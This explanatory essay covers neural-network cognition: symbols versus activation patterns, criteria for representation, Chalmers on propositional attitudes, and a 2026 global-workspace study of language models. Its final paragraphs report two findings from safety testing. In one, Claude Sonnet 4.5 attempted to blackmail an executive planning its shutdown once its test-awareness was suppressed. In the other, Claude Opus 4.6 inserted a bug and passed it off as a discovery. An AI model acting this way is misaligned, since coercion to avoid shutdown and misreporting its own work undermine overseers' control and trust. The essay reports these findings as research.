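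Searle objected that a moving magnet has physical effects, while a formal program has none of its own. A running program does have them, through its chip, so his objection rests on the claim that which program a chip runs depends on an observer. A greater weakness in the analogy is that physicists can calculate which waves are visible, but no theory specifies how much symbol-shuffling, or what kind, amounts to understanding.

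These replies work as defences, but they don't show that a network has cognition. Being made of weighted sums is not evidence for cognition, because the formula ReLU(Wx + b) also describes the random networks in Heap and colleagues' tests and the giant lookup table. The comparison with brains shows that simple parts can add up to a mind, but not that any particular arrangement of them does. A positive case for cognition has to come from how the sums are organised.

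### Patterns and symbols

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the organisation has to include symbols with parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, like the words in a sentence. But a network with one unit for John, one for Mary and one for loving couldn't tell the two thoughts apart, because all three units would be active for both. A network with a separate unit for each whole thought could tell them apart, but then it would be a coincidence that anyone who can think one can also think the other.

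Paul Smolensky took the other side the same year. He held that an accurate account of cognition must describe patterns of activation across many units, few of which mean much on their own. In his view, symbols and rules describe those patterns approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

Smolensky also worked out how a pattern of activations could have parts. Each item gets a vector, each role gets another, and their product uvᵀ, the same form as a subcomponent, stands for the item in that role. If John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's role is (0, 1), the two thoughts come out as follows:

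| Thought | John as lover | John as loved | Mary as lover | Mary as loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the vectors for John and Mary without their roles would give (1, 1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". With the roles included, a later layer can compute who the lover is using ordinary weighted sums. Patterns over hundreds of units can also represent the items, in which case no single unit stands for John.

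Fodor and Pylyshyn replied to proposals of this kind that such a network would simply implement a system of symbols, which they had always accepted was possible. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that they never said how to tell whether a network implements one. Its tests found representations that met several criteria for concepts but failed those about causality.

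There is now some direct evidence of roles. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes experiments by Feng and colleagues on sentences about where people live. The vectors for a name and a country that belonged together shared values in a particular part of the space, so the researchers could tell from the activations that, for example, Greg lives in Italy. If this is common, both sides were partly right, because the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for exists in activation patterns.

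### When does a neuron represent something?

We have been saying that activations represent things, but "represent" can mean very little. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes weaker and stronger concepts of representation, and the weakest requires only that a state carry information about something. By that standard your heart rate represents how excited you are, and any neuron whose activation varies with the input represents the input, even if its weights are random.

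In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey objected to saying that something represents whatever it reliably responds to. A gun's firing pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody would say that the pin represents the trigger. Similarly, we can call a neuron that reliably responds to edges an edge detector, but saying that it represents edges explains nothing more unless the rest of the network uses its activation as a stand-in for an edge.

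In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter test with three criteria. The first two, quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property and that the system uses this information to perform its task. The third is that the pattern can misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that judges whether things are the same and is almost always right. When its internal state represents two different inputs as the same and it gives the wrong label, the misrepresentation helps explain the mistake.

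Not everyone accepts the last criterion, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* argues that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything on its own, so it shouldn't be part of a test for whether something is a representation. Chalmers regards misrepresentation as a standard a theory of content should meet, and thinks information and use determine the content.

We can apply the criteria to two cases from earlier sections: the neuron in InceptionV1 that Cammarata now describes as a V-shape detector, and the controller that balances a pole.

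| | V-shape neuron's activation | Controller's row of weights | Controller's sum, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, about V shapes and also about cats and cars | None about the pole's current state | Yes, about a mixture of four measurements |
| Use | Likely, but needs an experiment | The system uses the row, but not as information about the pole | Yes, its sign decides the push |
| Misrepresentation | Depends on what the neuron represents | No | Yes, for instance with a faulty sensor |

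The neuron responds to the corner of a pool table. This response is correct if the neuron represents V shapes but an error if it represents cats and cars. Its activation carries information about both, so researchers can't tell which it represents from a list of the images that activate it. They might be able to tell by testing how the network uses the activation. For example, they could raise it on unrelated images and check whether the scores rise only for cats and cars or also for other pointed things.

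The controller's weights are (1.0, 1.7, 19, 3.5) whether the pole is upright or falling, so they can't carry information about which is happening. They may carry information about the task, since a longer pole would probably need different weights. Chalmers makes a related distinction for beliefs. He would look for a network's current judgments in its activations and its standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in its weights.

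The sum s is a better candidate for a representation. If the pole tilts by 0.05 radians and the other measurements are zero, s is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. If a faulty sensor reports −0.05 instead, s is −0.95 and the cart moves the wrong way. We could say that s has misrepresented which push the pole needs. But an upright pole on a cart 0.95 units from the centre also gives 0.95, so s doesn't represent the tilt and is more like an instruction than a description.

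A sum of four products meets all three criteria, or comes close, which suggests that the criteria are a weak test for cognition. They distinguish representations from mere correlations, but many simple devices have representations.

### From features to beliefs and goals

An ordinary propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. Chalmers defines *generalized propositional attitudes* so that having one doesn't require a mind. For example, he says a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. He thinks we need to find at least generalized attitudes in AI systems, because most interpretability research doesn't get as far as identifying them.

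Suppose a tool shows that features for "kill" and "humans" are both active. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so we need to know the proposition the concepts form. Even the proposition isn't enough, because a model that believes "an earthquake has struck" is very different from one that wants it to be true, or one that only assumes it for the sake of argument.

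Existing methods are only a partial solution. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to look for, but most seem to correspond to concepts, and some of those may not represent concepts at all. A feature for sycophancy is active when a model flatters someone, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so the feature might mark a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept.

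Other researchers have edited what look like beliefs in a language model. They changed certain weights in its middle layers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily complete that sentence, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

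A stronger case comes from a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained classifiers to predict from its activations whether each square held a black or white piece. They then altered the activations so that the classifier labelled a black piece as white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is evidence both that the activations carry information about the board and that the network uses it. Chalmers thinks the two together make a better case that the network has an attitude to a proposition about the board than either would alone.

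Goals are harder to identify. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This definition depends on both actions and beliefs, so even an accurate reading of a single layer could not establish a goal. On the most popular philosophical theories, what a state is about also depends partly on how the system is connected to its environment. If they are right, even complete knowledge of the weights and activations would not fully determine what a state is about.

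Chalmers also considers the objection that the algorithm already explains everything a model does. He agrees that an algorithmic explanation may predict the model's behaviour better, but people may be unable to follow it, and it wouldn't give the model's reasons.

### A workspace in the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, is an attempt to connect a network's arithmetic with global workspace theory, a theory of the mind. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that run in parallel and without awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace, where it is available to many of these processes at once.

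The theory is most directly about *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. Philosophers distinguish this from *phenomenal consciousness*, or having subjective experiences. One of the main disputes in the field is whether a system could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

Gurnee and colleagues started from the fact that people can usually report what they are conscious of. They looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later, using a method they call the Jacobian lens:

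J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

J is a table of slopes showing how much a small change in the residual stream at one layer changes the stream at the final layer, at the same token or a later one, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a state with that row measures how strongly the state disposes the model to produce the token. Unlike ordinary vocabulary projection, the lens includes the average effect of the later layers.

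Only about 25 of these token directions are clearly active at a time. The researchers call the states that a few of them can make up the *J-space*. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of the experiments swapped one token's direction for another's and left the rest of the state alone. These are some results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
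|---|---|
| The item the model had picked, such as soccer, just before it named it | The new item was among the model's top five answers 88% of the time |
| An unspoken step in a question, such as "spider" in "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs" | The top answer changed to match 70% of the time, for example from 8 to 6 when "ant" replaced "spider" |
| A word such as "France" in questions about its capital, language and continent | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap |
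| "Spanish" to "French" while the model dealt with a Spanish passage | It called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but went on writing in Spanish |

The first result is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The second is more informative, because the model never says "spider". It could still be misleading if the direction for "spider" partly included the direction for "8". The researchers checked this by swapping the answers directly, and found that swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth.

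They also estimated the direction for each unspoken step without the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space carried only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from entering the J-space further on. I put more weight on this comparison than on any of the swaps in the table, because it shows that the model doesn't reason with most of what it represents about a concept.

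When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions at every token, the model still judged grammar and sentiment about as well as before. But its accuracy fell on questions that required a step it didn't state, almost to zero when the removal covered enough layers. The removal did less harm when the model could reason in writing. Without the J-space, it solved maths problems much better if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once.

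The workspace spans a band of layers, from about a third of the way through the network to shortly before the output, and is not located in any single layer or neuron. Within that band, an MLP amplifies the token directions up to ten times as much as random ones, but amplifies the output directions of individual neurons about as much as random ones. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that this differs from their picture of the brain, in which certain cells specialise in the workspace.

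Gurnee and colleagues infer that language models have several functional properties that theorists associate with conscious access. They don't claim the models reproduce the whole architecture, because a transformer has no obviously separate modules and no loops within a single pass. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether any experiment could settle the question.

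The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. When asked to describe its stream of consciousness, the model normally used the language of experience, but without the strongest J-space directions it sounded flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described an imagined person opening a letter. Novelists can write this way about characters who don't exist, so these results don't show that the model has experiences itself.

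Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark. They think being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, so they see no barrier in principle to a conscious machine. But they advise caution about comparing the model with people, since it has no body or lasting memory of its conversations.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a unified workspace. The lens picks out directions that strongly affect later words, but each direction could do so through a separate mechanism. They consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has found, but remain very uncertain about subjective experience.

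Chalmers's problem with features also applies to the lens. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. Removing the directions for these and similar words cut how often the model described the situation as a test from 71% to 3%, and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. We would expect roughly this result from removing a belief that the scenario was staged.

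In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens again showed "fake" as the model wrote that it would add the bug. This time the word fits an intention better than a belief. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together, so a reader needs the surrounding text to tell whether the model has noticed a fake or is about to make one.
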